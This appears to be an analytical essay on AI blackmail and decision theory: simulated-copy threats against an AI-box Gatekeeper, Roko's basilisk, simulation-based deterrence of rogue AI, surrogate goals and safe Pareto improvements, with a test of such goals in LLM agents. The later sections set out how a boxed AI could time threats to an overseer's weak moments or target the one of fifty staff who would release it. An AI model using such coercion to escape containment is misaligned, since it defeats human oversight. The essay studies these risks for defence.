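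### What a copy's decision does

A copy cannot let the AI out of the box, so its answer is useful to the AI only as a prediction of what the original will say. Since the copies reason as Dave does from the same experiences, all of them will give the same answer. If Dave yields, the original yields too, whether Dave is the original or a copy. If the copies are accurate, yielding is therefore certain to release the AI, though Dave thinks the chance is only one in a million.

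A Gatekeeper who fears what the AI would do to other people cares a great deal about the consequences of releasing it. A purely selfish one may not, since he is probably a copy and can leave the original to deal with them. But he should also ask why the AI made the copies. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) compares a policy of yielding with a policy of refusing. If the AI makes a million copies only of people who would yield, a policy of refusing keeps it from making them.

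The AI may still need one copy to find out what Dave would do, and it may have to threaten that copy. Yudkowsky's claim that he will never be in this situation can therefore be relied on only for the original Yudkowsky. Someone known to refuse such threats who hears one should suspect that he is a copy in the AI's trial run. If the copy refuses, the AI drops the plan and the original never hears about it. The AI could torture the copy anyway, but it would gain nothing, because nobody outside would know.

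Dr. Evil could reason in a similar way before any message arrives. Elga imagines him thinking that he is certainly Dr. Evil, and that any duplicates the Force is foolish enough to create are no concern of his. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should not believe this after reading the message, but it looks much better as a policy. If the Force knew that Dr. Evil and every duplicate would ignore the threat, it would have no reason to make a duplicate.

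Elga distinguishes what Dr. Evil should believe from what he should do given his beliefs and values, and argues almost entirely about belief. Elga could be right about the odds that Dr. Evil is the duplicate even if surrendering is a bad policy. Someone who agrees with Parfit would still tell Dr. Evil to surrender once the message has arrived, because the duplicate already exists and a policy of ignoring threats has already failed to prevent this one.

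Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion, but for another reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each to be tortured if it surrendered. When he read the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil by creating millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

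A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed that the Gatekeeper counter the threat by committing himself to asking a future friendly AI to simulate vast numbers of people in his position, and to give each one who refuses the boxed AI's demand a surprise party and a blissful life. If he trusts the promise, he should think he is far more likely to get a party than to be tortured. But he has to predict that somebody will build the friendly AI and that it will cooperate, and a hostile AI can promise future simulations too.

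Other commenters looked for proof that they were not copies. One would demand that the AI physically torture him for a minute. If it succeeded, he would let it out, and if it failed, he would conclude that he was outside the box. But failure does not prove this, because an AI that wants to learn what the original will do has to give the copy the same experiences as the original, including seeing the AI fail the test.

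### Caring about the copies

In Wei Dai's version, the AI has already run the copies of Dave and tortured those who refused to let it out. If Dave is somehow sure that he is the original, and he cares about the copies for their own sake, the decision theories disagree about what he should do.

- **CDT:** He refuses, because nothing he does now can undo their torture.
- **EDT:** Refusing would be terrible news, since it would mean that a million people just like him had refused and suffered. He yields if he cares enough about them.
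- **FDT:** The copies' answers depended on the same procedure as his, so he cannot dismiss their torture as past. But the AI's plans depended on that procedure too, so he asks whether it would have run the copies if it had foreseen a refusal.

For an FDT agent, whether refusing is the better policy depends on how often the AI mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse. Suppose the AI threatens to torture a million copies, and Dave counts each copy's torture as a loss of 200. If the AI threatens everyone who would yield, refusing is the better policy (e·h < r·d) only if the AI threatens fewer than one refuser in four million.

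Caring about simulated people therefore makes a target easier to blackmail. A commenter pointed out that a friendly AI would have this weakness when dealing with a hostile one. A hostile AI that cares only about paperclips might not, because nobody can hurt it by creating a paperclip and then melting it. (Another participant answered that such an AI would be bothered by the melting all the same.)

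Another commenter argued that if the copies count morally, they should also have a vote. If a trillion copies all refuse, each has chosen to risk torture to save humanity. This argument has some force if they are exact copies who know what they are risking, but none if the AI has altered them or picked different victims.

Even without the vote, refusing may do less harm. Torturing a million copies for a thousand years each would add up to a billion years of torture, or about six weeks for every person now alive. Someone who expects a freed AI to kill everybody might accept that, but would need to reconsider if the AI could run a trillion copies.

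If Dave's exact copies all refuse, the AI might simulate people who closely resemble him but would let it out. These simulations give him little reason to doubt that he is the real Dave, because once he finds himself refusing, he knows he isn't one of them. The AI can only use them as hostages, threatening to torture them unless the real Dave gives in. The usual argument for ignoring threats then applies, with the usual exceptions for an AI that misjudges him or has already committed itself.

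### Copies built from a conversation

A text conversation gives the AI very little to build a copy from. If Dave types 10,000 words in a day, the AI receives about 60 kilobytes, while his brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. One commenter compared the task to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. An AI that had also read years of his messages could imitate him better, but it would still have to guess nearly everything he never wrote down.

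Another commenter pointed out that this might not reassure Dave. The AI could invent a person, childhood included, who had no way to compare himself with the man outside, and Dave might be such a person.

Elga's paper suggests an answer based on the difference between being wrong about the world and being wrong about who you are. Dup is right about what happened to Dr. Evil and wrong only about whether it happened to him. A person with an invented childhood is wrong about the world, because nobody ever had that childhood. Elga thinks it is reasonable to give very little credence to the possibility that our experience has misled us about the world, even if we can't rule it out. Someone who knows he has duplicates can't rely on that default, because he only has to work out which of them he is.

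But Elga assumes that Dr. Evil is confident that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. If Dave thinks the AI can, he has less reason to trust his memories. He also has less reason to believe in the AI, the box and the Gatekeeper's job, since he knows about them from the same memories.

### What Roko's basilisk needs

In July 2010, Roko suggested on LessWrong that a future superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to reducing it. This threat, known as Roko's basilisk, can influence only people who work out for themselves what a future AI would do.

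Roko was thinking of a benevolent AI based on "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that pursues human goals while allowing for moral progress. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, and the prospect of punishment would encourage people to help. He thought it would especially target people who had thought of the argument, because they were best placed to predict it.

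LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk* explains the mechanism using two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If she has his source code and is certain that he will exist, she knows what he will do and has a reason to leave the money.

For this to work on real people, four things have to be true.

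1. The AI gains something by punishing people after it exists.
2. People can predict it well enough for their choices to depend on what it will really do.
3. It can tell who knew about it and who would have yielded.
4. No other possible AI makes the opposite demand.

An agent's decision theory matters most to whether it gains from punishment. If Bob followed causal decision theory (CDT), Alice could see from his code that he would not bother to punish her. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) could take into account how its policy affected people who predicted it.

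People dispute whether a capable AI would reason like that. In a later LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that an AI that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) would want to start honouring acausal deals, but only those that begin after it changes. Similarly, the AI in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail sees no point in rewriting itself for a researcher who already has its old code. Such an AI would never punish anyone for what they did before it existed. Another participant replied that an AI might learn the more general theory before it became superintelligent and have no reason to go back. The answer was that such a design is possible, but somebody would have to build it in. This seems right, although people might well do that by accident.

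If an AI valued one person's help a million times as much as it wanted to avoid punishing one refuser, it could gain on balance even if only about one person in a million yielded. But those people would have to yield because they correctly predicted that the AI would punish refusers. Someone who has read about the basilisk and donates out of fear is responding to a story. He would donate whether or not the future AI punished anybody, so the AI can get his donation without punishing anyone. This is true even for an FDT agent, because the donor's choice doesn't depend on what the agent decides.

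Yudkowsky made much the same point on Reddit in 2014. He argued that an AI that could influence people this way would prefer that they believe its threat and that it not have to carry it out, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer to betray an opponent who trusts him. He thought that nobody, including himself, knew enough about such an AI to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

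To punish the right people, the AI would have to know who had heard the argument and how each of them would have responded to a credible threat. Many of them might be dead, and it could punish those only as copies built from whatever records survived. It also has little reason to punish people who would never have given in. If it correctly spares them, and those who yield have helped it, the only people left to punish are those it has misjudged and those who would have yielded but did not find the threat convincing.

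RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which advises people to believe in God because they have so much to lose if he exists and they don't believe. A standard objection to the wager is that a different god might punish the believers. Similarly, a different AI might punish everyone who helped the basilisk.

The two threats cancel out only if they are equally likely. If the punishment would be 20,000 times as bad for a person as helping, he should help once the basilisk is more likely than its rival by more than one chance in 20,000. Few people could claim to know the probabilities that precisely for AIs nobody has designed, but the objection won't much reassure someone who thinks either threat is even slightly more likely than the other.

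These failures do not make the probability exactly zero. In the later LessWrong exchange, one participant feared that his response to the basilisk could change the chance of something significant by more than one in a thousand. Another guessed about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. He reasoned that someone would have to have recorded enough of his brain, and the AI would have to find him worth simulating, hold his past conduct against him, and torture him even though this achieved nothing, without any other AI stopping it.

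Someone who multiplies a tiny probability by a large enough punishment can still decide to help. This is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens an astronomical harm that he is almost certainly unable to cause. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the stranger tells an AI that cares only about paperclips that he will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a few resources. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real could be enough to make the AI comply. An agent with a policy of complying would be an easy target, because anybody can make such a threat without the power to carry it out. This is a good reason to adopt a policy of refusing, but it doesn't show that the expected loss from refusing is small.

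### The ban on the topic

Roko mentioned that his idea had given one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied in an angry comment. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a paper that treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, dates the comment to 24 July 2010. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only this could give such an AI a motive to follow through. He also repeated his rule of accepting trades and ignoring blackmail. He then deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years.

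The advice to ignore blackmail fits awkwardly with the advice to avoid thinking about the blackmailer. If ignoring blackmail works, the blackmailer gains nothing from a person who imagines it in perfect detail and still refuses. Avoiding the thought helps only if the person might give in, or if the AI might commit itself to punishing him regardless.

Outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong users believed Roko. A 2014 Slate article said the basilisk endangered only people who had committed themselves to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. This is partly right, because the theory makes acausal threats conceivable. But the theory may also favour refusing them, and according to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, nobody has formally shown that agents following such theories give in to blackmail. The entry also says that the articles describing frightened LessWrong users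 offered no evidence beyond the ban.

Yudkowsky later explained his reaction more fully on Reddit. He had been shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, promptly published it. He says he never considered Roko's version correct, but feared that an unknown variant might work. He saw no reason to leave the idea on the site, since knowing about it could not benefit anyone. He now describes yelling at Roko and deleting the post as very foolish. The ban drew far more attention to the basilisk than the post had.

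People still bring up the basilisk in arguments about AI. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) opens with it and calls it popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists" and people in the technology industry. It is well known among them, but LessWrong users mostly rejected it.

A boxed AI could use the basilisk's fame without making a threat itself. One LessWrong user suggested that it might claim that only it could protect humanity from the basilisk.

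### Threatening the AI with simulation

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations against a hostile AI. He imagined that in 2040 humans would create either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and which would destroy humanity to get the computing power. People alive in 2007 can publicly promise that, if the friendly AI comes first, they will ask it around 2050 to simulate the rogue AI that might have existed. The simulated AI would have the same beliefs and observations as the real one would have had, up to the moment when it decides whether to attack. They also promise to switch it off if it attacks and to let it finish its calculation if it spares humanity.

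A real rogue AI that has read the internet will know about the promise. It can't tell whether it is the real one in 2040 or the simulation in 2050, so it may decide to spare humanity in case it is being tested.

Let *s* be the chance that the AI is in the simulation, *x* the share of its goal that it gives up by sparing humanity if it is real, and *w* the share that it receives for sparing humanity if it is simulated. It does better by sparing humanity when

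s·w > (1 − s)·x.

For the AI with the number to calculate, *w* is 1, because finishing the calculation in the simulation achieves its whole goal. If sparing humanity would mean giving up 1% of that goal, a chance of about 1% that it is in a simulation is enough to make sparing humanity worthwhile.

An AI that wants to control as much of the universe as possible is harder to satisfy. In a later version called the Open Promise, Nelson limited what humans would have to commit to about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. An AI that thought itself 50% likely to be simulated would then give up at most a hundred-thousandth of what it could take. That might be plenty for humanity, since a hundred-thousandth of the galaxy's stars is at least a million. But *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a list on Nelson's blog of ways the plan could fail, points out that even a small change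 of plan might involve a minimum loss or risk for the AI that exceeds anything humans could offer.

Nelson noticed the resemblance to Elga's paper, and suspected that Elga himself would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place. The cases differ because Dr. Evil and Dup live in the same world, while the rogue AI and its simulation belong to different possible worlds, since the simulation exists only if humans built a friendly AI. The AI therefore cannot use indifference alone to work out how likely it is to be simulated. It has to judge how likely humans were to build a friendly AI, and perhaps how much the number of simulations matters.

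Nelson's plan has the same weakness as the basilisk. By 2050, the humans who made the promise are safe, so keeping it protects nobody in their world. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* lists this as a credibility gap, because people might no longer want to keep the promise, or might keep it only in some trivial way. It adds that a friendly AI with an unusual decision theory might run the simulations without any promise. The plan has an advantage over the basilisk because the rogue AI can read the promise, whereas nobody today can read the basilisk's code.

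### Whether the AI could ignore the promise

A LessWrong user objected that, before it first looked at the outside world, a rogue AI could rewrite itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. The humans simulating it would then find that it had committed itself first. The reply was that this defeats the plan only if every rogue AI does it and every simulation of this kind counts as a threat.

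The AI might also ignore the promise as a matter of policy. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* includes the possibility that the AI regards the plan as coercion and therefore ignores it or retaliates. An earlier list on the same blog mentions an AI with a built-in rule against letting others manipulate it through reward or punishment. It also mentions an AI, perhaps one that follows EDT, that creates many simulated copies of itself. This would be Elga's brain race with the rogue AI in place of Dr. Evil. Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of working but might be worth trying because so much was at stake.

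Whether a rational AI would ignore the promise depends partly on whether the promise is a threat or an offer. If no AI could respond to incentives, humans would have no reason to run the simulation, and the simulated AI would never exist. Switching it off after an attack therefore leaves it no worse off than it would have been without the promise, while letting it finish its calculation leaves it better off. On this view the promise is an offer, and an AI that ignores threats but accepts trades could still accept it. Some of the people who discussed Nelson's plan recast it in a similar way, as cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs that simulate one another.

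*Message to Any Future AI*, a text written for a future AI to find, argues that the AI is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, that tests whether it is benevolent towards humans. An AI that accepted this could never be sure the test was over, so it would have a reason to keep behaving well. But it might also conclude that other possible simulators wanted something quite different from it, and people can raise the same objection to the basilisk.

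The plan would be easier to ignore if the humans promised to torture the simulated AI for attacking, or to destroy things it values. That would be a threat, and carrying it out would take resources without benefiting the humans in their own world. A rogue AI could ignore it for the same reasons a Gatekeeper can ignore a boxed AI's threats.

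## Limiting the damage when threats are made anyway

A known refuser still receives some threats, because an AI may misjudge him, may have committed itself to punishing everyone who refuses, or may not care what it loses by punishing him. Each such threat loses him 200, when yielding would have lost him only 50. If one refuser in ten receives such a threat, refusers lose 20 on average. He could reduce this loss by yielding occasionally, but too rarely to make threatening him worthwhile. He could also get the AI to aim its threats at something that doesn't matter to him.

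### Yielding too rarely for threats to pay

Mikhail Samin (2024), in *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, recommends giving in with a fixed probability. He starts from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

A responder who rejects every offer below $5 gives the proposer no reason to offer less. But if the proposer offers $4 anyway, the responder gets nothing. Samin takes a better strategy from Yudkowsky's online fiction *planecrash*, the same one Yudkowsky applied to commitment races. The responder accepts $4 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer then averages just under $5, so he gains nothing by offering less, and the responder averages about $3.30 instead of nothing.

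The same rule applies to worse offers. If the proposer would keep *x* dollars, and *x* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/*x*, which is about 55% for an offer of $1. A reader of the post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which would be 40% for $4. This also removes the reward for greed, but the responder turns down money more often than necessary.

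An AI that makes no threat gets zero, so to deter a threat the Gatekeeper only has to keep the AI's average result from making one below zero. In the running example, he can yield with any probability below the break-even point of 17.5%. If he yields 17% of the time, the AI gains an average of 17 from his yielding, loses 16.6 from punishing him and loses 1 from making the threat, for a net loss of 0.6. If it threatens him anyway, he loses 174.5 on average, instead of the 200 he would lose if he never yielded.

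He saves so little because the AI loses only 20 by punishing him. If it lost 200, he could yield 66% of the time and cut his average loss to 101. Samin's own example is a game of chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, while a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 5. Samin treats a result of 2 each as fair, since the drivers could average that by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, his agent swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than the fair 2, and the agent loses about 4 on average instead of 100.

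None of this helps a Gatekeeper who would lose more by yielding than by being punished. If he counts the AI's release as a loss of 1,000, yielding 17% of the time raises his average loss from 200 to 336.

### When the Gatekeeper misjudges the AI

To pick a safe probability of yielding, the Gatekeeper has to know what the AI gains if he yields (g) and what it loses if it punishes him (k). Suppose he thinks g is 100 and k is 20, and yields 17% of the time. The table shows what happens if his estimates are wrong.

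| The AI's real payoffs | Break-even chance of yielding | AI's average result if he yields 17% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| g = 100, k = 20 | 17.5% | −0.6 |
| g = 1,000, k = 20 | 2.1% | +152.4 |
| g = 100, k = 0, or the AI is bluffing | 1% | +16 |
| g = 100, k = 200 | 67% | −150 |

If release is worth ten times what he thought, his occasional yielding makes him a profitable target. If he is unsure whether g is 100 or 1,000, he has to use the lower of the two limits and yield only 2% of the time, which reduces his average loss from 200 to 197. Samin accepts this, and advises anyone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in.

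Even if the Gatekeeper estimates the payoffs correctly, the AI may misjudge how likely he is to yield. If he yields 17% of the time, the AI expects to lose only 0.6 by threatening him, so overestimating his chance of yielding by one percentage point would lead it to make the threat. If such errors raised the share of threats that reach him from 10% to 12%, his average loss would be 20.9, slightly more than the 20 from always refusing. Yielding 10% of the time leaves more margin for error, because the AI then expects to lose 9, but it saves him an average of only 15 per threat received.

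He must also decide only once whether to yield. If the AI repeats its demand five times before punishing him, and he has a separate 17% chance of yielding each time, he will yield about 61% of the time and the AI will end at least 47 ahead on average.

Commenters on the post found a related problem in bargaining. A proposer could open by demanding $9, which the responder accepts a little over half the time, and offer an even split if rejected. He would average about $7. A boxed AI could likewise demand its release and then fall back on asking for a faster connection. Samin suggests always rejecting the first offer from a proposer who does this, explaining the strategy, and making clear that the next offer is the last. But people sometimes have an honest reason to come back with a better offer, such as having learned what the goods are worth. The commenter who raised this saw no rule that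 would allow for such cases without letting others abuse it.

Samin would respond in the same way to a threatener that can no longer change its behaviour, like the rock with an ultimatum on it in the debate about commitment races. One commenter objected that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that the kind of agent he describes swerves for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody made to influence it. The agent therefore has to know where the boulder came from, just as the Gatekeeper has to know why an AI began torturing copies. The commenter also asked whether anyone could derive the strategy from a formal decision theory. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party that this was an open problem.

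The symmetry objection from the discussion of commitment races applies here too, because a threatener can also adopt a fixed policy and wait for its targets to adapt. The commenter who raised it wasn't convinced that anything reliably favors the targets, but mentioned an argument that agents that can see each other's reasoning could avoid most of the harm from carried-out threats, even if they couldn't prevent the threats.

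### Surrogate goals

One way to limit the damage is to give the threatener something harmless to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, according to the Center's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017), Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, she changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, because the sphere would be a disaster by her new goals. But if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she is still alive, and the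 sphere does no harm by her original goals.

Suppose the target in the running example yields to 30% of threats. The AI gains 15 on average from each threat, and the target loses 155, mostly from punishment. The target then comes to strongly dislike the AI deleting some of its own work, which would lose the AI 20, as much as punishing him would. If the AI threatens to do that instead, and the target still yields 30% of the time, the AI still gains 15. By his original values, the target now loses only 15, all from yielding.

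The AI has no reason to resist the target's adoption of a surrogate goal, and would prefer the new threat if it were slightly easier to carry out. This is an advantage over a policy of refusal, which a threatener might try to deter by punishing anyone who adopts it. However, surrogate goals don't stop the target from losing resources when he yields.

For the threat to move to the new target, several conditions have to hold.

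- **The threatener believes in the new goal.** Alice has a reason to hide her dislike of platinum spheres once she has it, so she should announce the change before she makes it. An AI's designers could build the goal in from the start, and others might verify it by inspecting or simulating the AI.
- **The target yields as often as before.** If he reasons that deleted work does him no real harm and stops yielding, the AI goes back to threatening torture.
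- **Threats remain about as attractive as before.** If the new goal makes them less attractive, the threatener may punish the target for adopting it, and would aim that punishment at what he originally cared about. If it makes them more attractive, he will receive more of them.
- **The new goal doesn't interfere with ordinary life.** Platinum spheres of that size are rare enough for Alice to ignore. Alternatively, she could care about the sphere only when somebody creates it as a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trades.

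These conditions can conflict when the threatener knows something the target doesn't. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a threatener who privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation. Suppose the AI would lose 10 by carrying out torture and 20 by deleting its work. If the target yields to 30% of either kind of threat, the AI gains 22 by threatening torture and 15 by threatening deletion, so it threatens torture.

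The target could make the two equally attractive by yielding to about 36% of deletion threats. But then an AI that would lose 20 by carrying out either threat also earns 22 instead of 15, so it has more reason to threaten him. He can't avoid both problems unless he knows which AI he is facing.

Baumann describes two other ways the idea could fail. Bob might threaten to kill Alice and make the sphere as well. It could help if Alice cared about the sphere's size, because Bob could then strengthen his threat by making a bigger one. Alice's relatives might also want her to live but choose different surrogate goals of their own. A threat to her life would then put pressure on the whole family, while a platinum sphere would frighten only Alice, so Bob might prefer to threaten her life.

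The new goal might not last, either. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them from threats as she had to protect her life, and may want to adopt another surrogate or drop this one. Yudkowsky, who had independently considered a similar idea, thought this problem defeated it. Baumann thinks she could commit to keeping her new goals. He adds that an updateless agent could follow a policy of treating threats about spheres as seriously as threats to its life, without changing its goals.

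### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone.

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An army can always defeat an unarmed rival, so both commissions will send one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The two parliaments can't predict whether this will happen, because they appointed the commissions to make decisions they didn't trust themselves to make.

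The parliaments can still limit the damage by changing their commissions' instructions. Each tells its commission to send only the country's leader, and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as just as bad as war. Each makes this conditional on the other doing the same, since otherwise an army could take the desert from an undefended leader. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should play it the same way. A commission that would have backed down still does, and if the two would have gone to war, their leaders meet in the desert and disagree instead.

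Formally, let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game under the new instructions, and Π the outcome the representatives reach. If u lists the payoffs to the original parties, Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ when

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every party.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need only two assumptions to show that the desert plan meets this definition. The first is that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and the second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to estimate the chance of war or agree on a fair division of the oil. In some games, only one side has to change its instructions, which is closer to the case of a target who adopts a surrogate goal alone. But deciding whether a given game has a safe improvement under these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method does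 it quickly for all large games.

Yudkowsky expects capable agents to avoid destructive conflicts without needing such devices. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a reason to doubt this. Even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different beliefs or take different shortcuts in their reasoning, and so make incompatible demands.

An agent might still refuse to join a plan that is good for everyone because it fears weakening its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* identifies conditions under which this fear is mistaken. In the program games it studies, a program that "renegotiates" first works out what would happen if both sides used their ordinary strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they use their ordinary strategies.

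For example, two assistant programs are arranging a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each program insists on its own employer's favourite, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. Programs that renegotiate can fall back on the third slot.

The paper proves that if agents are sure that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each expects to do at least as well with a program that renegotiates as with one that doesn't. Under similar assumptions, agents will also accept fallbacks that guarantee each of them at least its worst result among outcomes that waste nothing. In the running example, the Gatekeeper's worst such result is the loss of 50 from yielding. If the theorem applied to him, he could never lose 200 by refusing.

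### The Center's agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk has built its current research agenda around these ideas. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. This exception seems riskier than the Center acknowledges, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would have a motive to make humans unreachable.

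The Center plans to test whether current models endorse hasty, irreversible commitments that would prevent safe improvements later. It also plans to study when agents have reason to accept such improvements, and to make the case for these improvements to AI companies. It is preparing to hand over some of the research to AI systems, though it has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning on the subject.

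The theory still has gaps. The results on renegotiation assume that agents choose their commitments independently, which agents in a commitment race try to avoid. They also assume that agents can check how each other's programs would have behaved in different circumstances.

An AI may also demand more if it knows that a failed threat will end harmlessly, just as insurance can make people careless. The Center considers two safeguards. The first requires each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. The second, which is stricter, requires the demands it would have made if it had *known beforehand* that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side would not join, meets the first requirement but not the second. The Center has not settled which is necessary.

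### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one. They had GPT-4 draft scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, ending up with 101 that each had an ordinary threat and a harmless surrogate. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. They wanted the model to give in to the surrogate as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

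Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method. In that method, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally answers the rewritten version in a fresh context. The fresh context doesn't show that the original threat was harmless, so the model can't use that as a reason to refuse.

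The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, the method changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning.

These results are encouraging, but the task was narrow. Oesterheld and colleagues used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed only two answers, giving in or not. With GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before they could test anything. More importantly, no threatener in the experiment chose what to threaten, so the study shows that a model can keep its concessions the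 same, but not that a blackmailer would switch to the harmless threat.

### What a human Gatekeeper could use

A person can yield with a fixed probability by rolling dice, but only if the AI cannot predict the roll. Otherwise it will make its threat only when he is about to yield. He also has to abide by the result, which will usually mean accepting the punishment. One commenter on Samin's post wondered how anyone could do this in real life without being accused of gambling with lives. The method suits small requests better than a demand for release. Even then, he needs a good estimate of what the request is worth to the AI, which has a strong incentive to mislead him.

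Surrogate goals are harder for a person to adopt, since people can't simply decide to dread something harmless, such as a platinum sphere. Baumann suggests that people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books may work a little like surrogate goals, though he calls this debatable. A Gatekeeper who never yields could sincerely promise to treat threats of torture and threats to delete work alike, because he would ignore both. But if the AI suspects that only real torture would break his resolve, it will still threaten torture.

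A laboratory could instead give the surrogate goal to an AI system that answers threats on its behalf. The laboratory would have to do this before the boxed AI made any commitments, let the boxed AI verify the goal, and stop its own staff from overruling the system whenever they saw that the threat was harmless.

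## Human overseers as known refusers, and the evidence so far

A human Gatekeeper cannot show the boxed AI his source code or rewrite himself so that he cannot yield. He can tell the AI that he will refuse, but someone who would yield under pressure also has good reason to say that. An AI that values its release highly may find a threat worthwhile even if he is only about 2% likely to yield, and a typed promise is unlikely to convince it that the chance is lower.

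A human overseer could rely on a lock he can't open alone, but the AI sees only a text screen and may have no way to check that the lock exists. People without a lock would be tempted to claim they had one. So a human refuser may depend on the AI working out for itself that he would refuse.

### Who benefits when the AI predicts people well

An AI that has talked with its overseers for months might predict them much better than they can predict it. Suppose, in the running example, that 10 of 100 Gatekeepers would yield. If the AI can't tell which ones, it would lose 900 by threatening everybody, so it threatens nobody, and the majority who would refuse protect the few who would yield. If it can identify those ten, it threatens only them and gains 990.

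If 20 of the 100 would yield, even an AI that can't tell yielders from refusers gains by threatening everyone. If it learns to classify 95% of each group correctly and threatens only the people it expects to yield, it threatens 19 of the 20 yielders and 4 of the 80 refusers. This spares 76 people who would otherwise have suffered for refusing, but only one yielder.

A Gatekeeper may not know whether he would yield to a threat. Of the 23 people this AI threatens, 19 would yield, so anyone who receives a threat should think he is about 83% likely to do so, unless he has better evidence about himself than the AI has. He therefore has good reason to call a colleague at once instead of trusting his own resolve.

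A person's firmness also varies from hour to hour. A Gatekeeper might yield to a threat in only one hour out of a hundred, perhaps when he is exhausted or has had bad news from home. A threat made at a random time would probably fail, but an AI that can recognise the bad hour will wait for it. His average firmness gives him little protection against an AI that predicts him well enough, so he has to be firm even in his worst hours.

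He will probably find it much harder to predict the AI. He may not know how much it wants to get out, what it would lose by punishing him, or whether it is bluffing. As a result, the AI has less reason to make commitments that he couldn't detect, but he also can't work out how often he could safely yield.

### When one person out of fifty is enough

A laboratory may have many overseers, and the AI may need only one of them to give in. If each of 50 people has an independent 2% chance of giving in, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.98^50, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one would let the AI out.

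| What release requires | Chance that enough people yield |
|---|---|
| One particular overseer | 2% |
| Any one of 50 | 64% |
| Any two of 50 | 26% |
| Two named overseers, independently | 0.04% |
| Two named overseers, if 1% of threats would sway anybody | about 1% |

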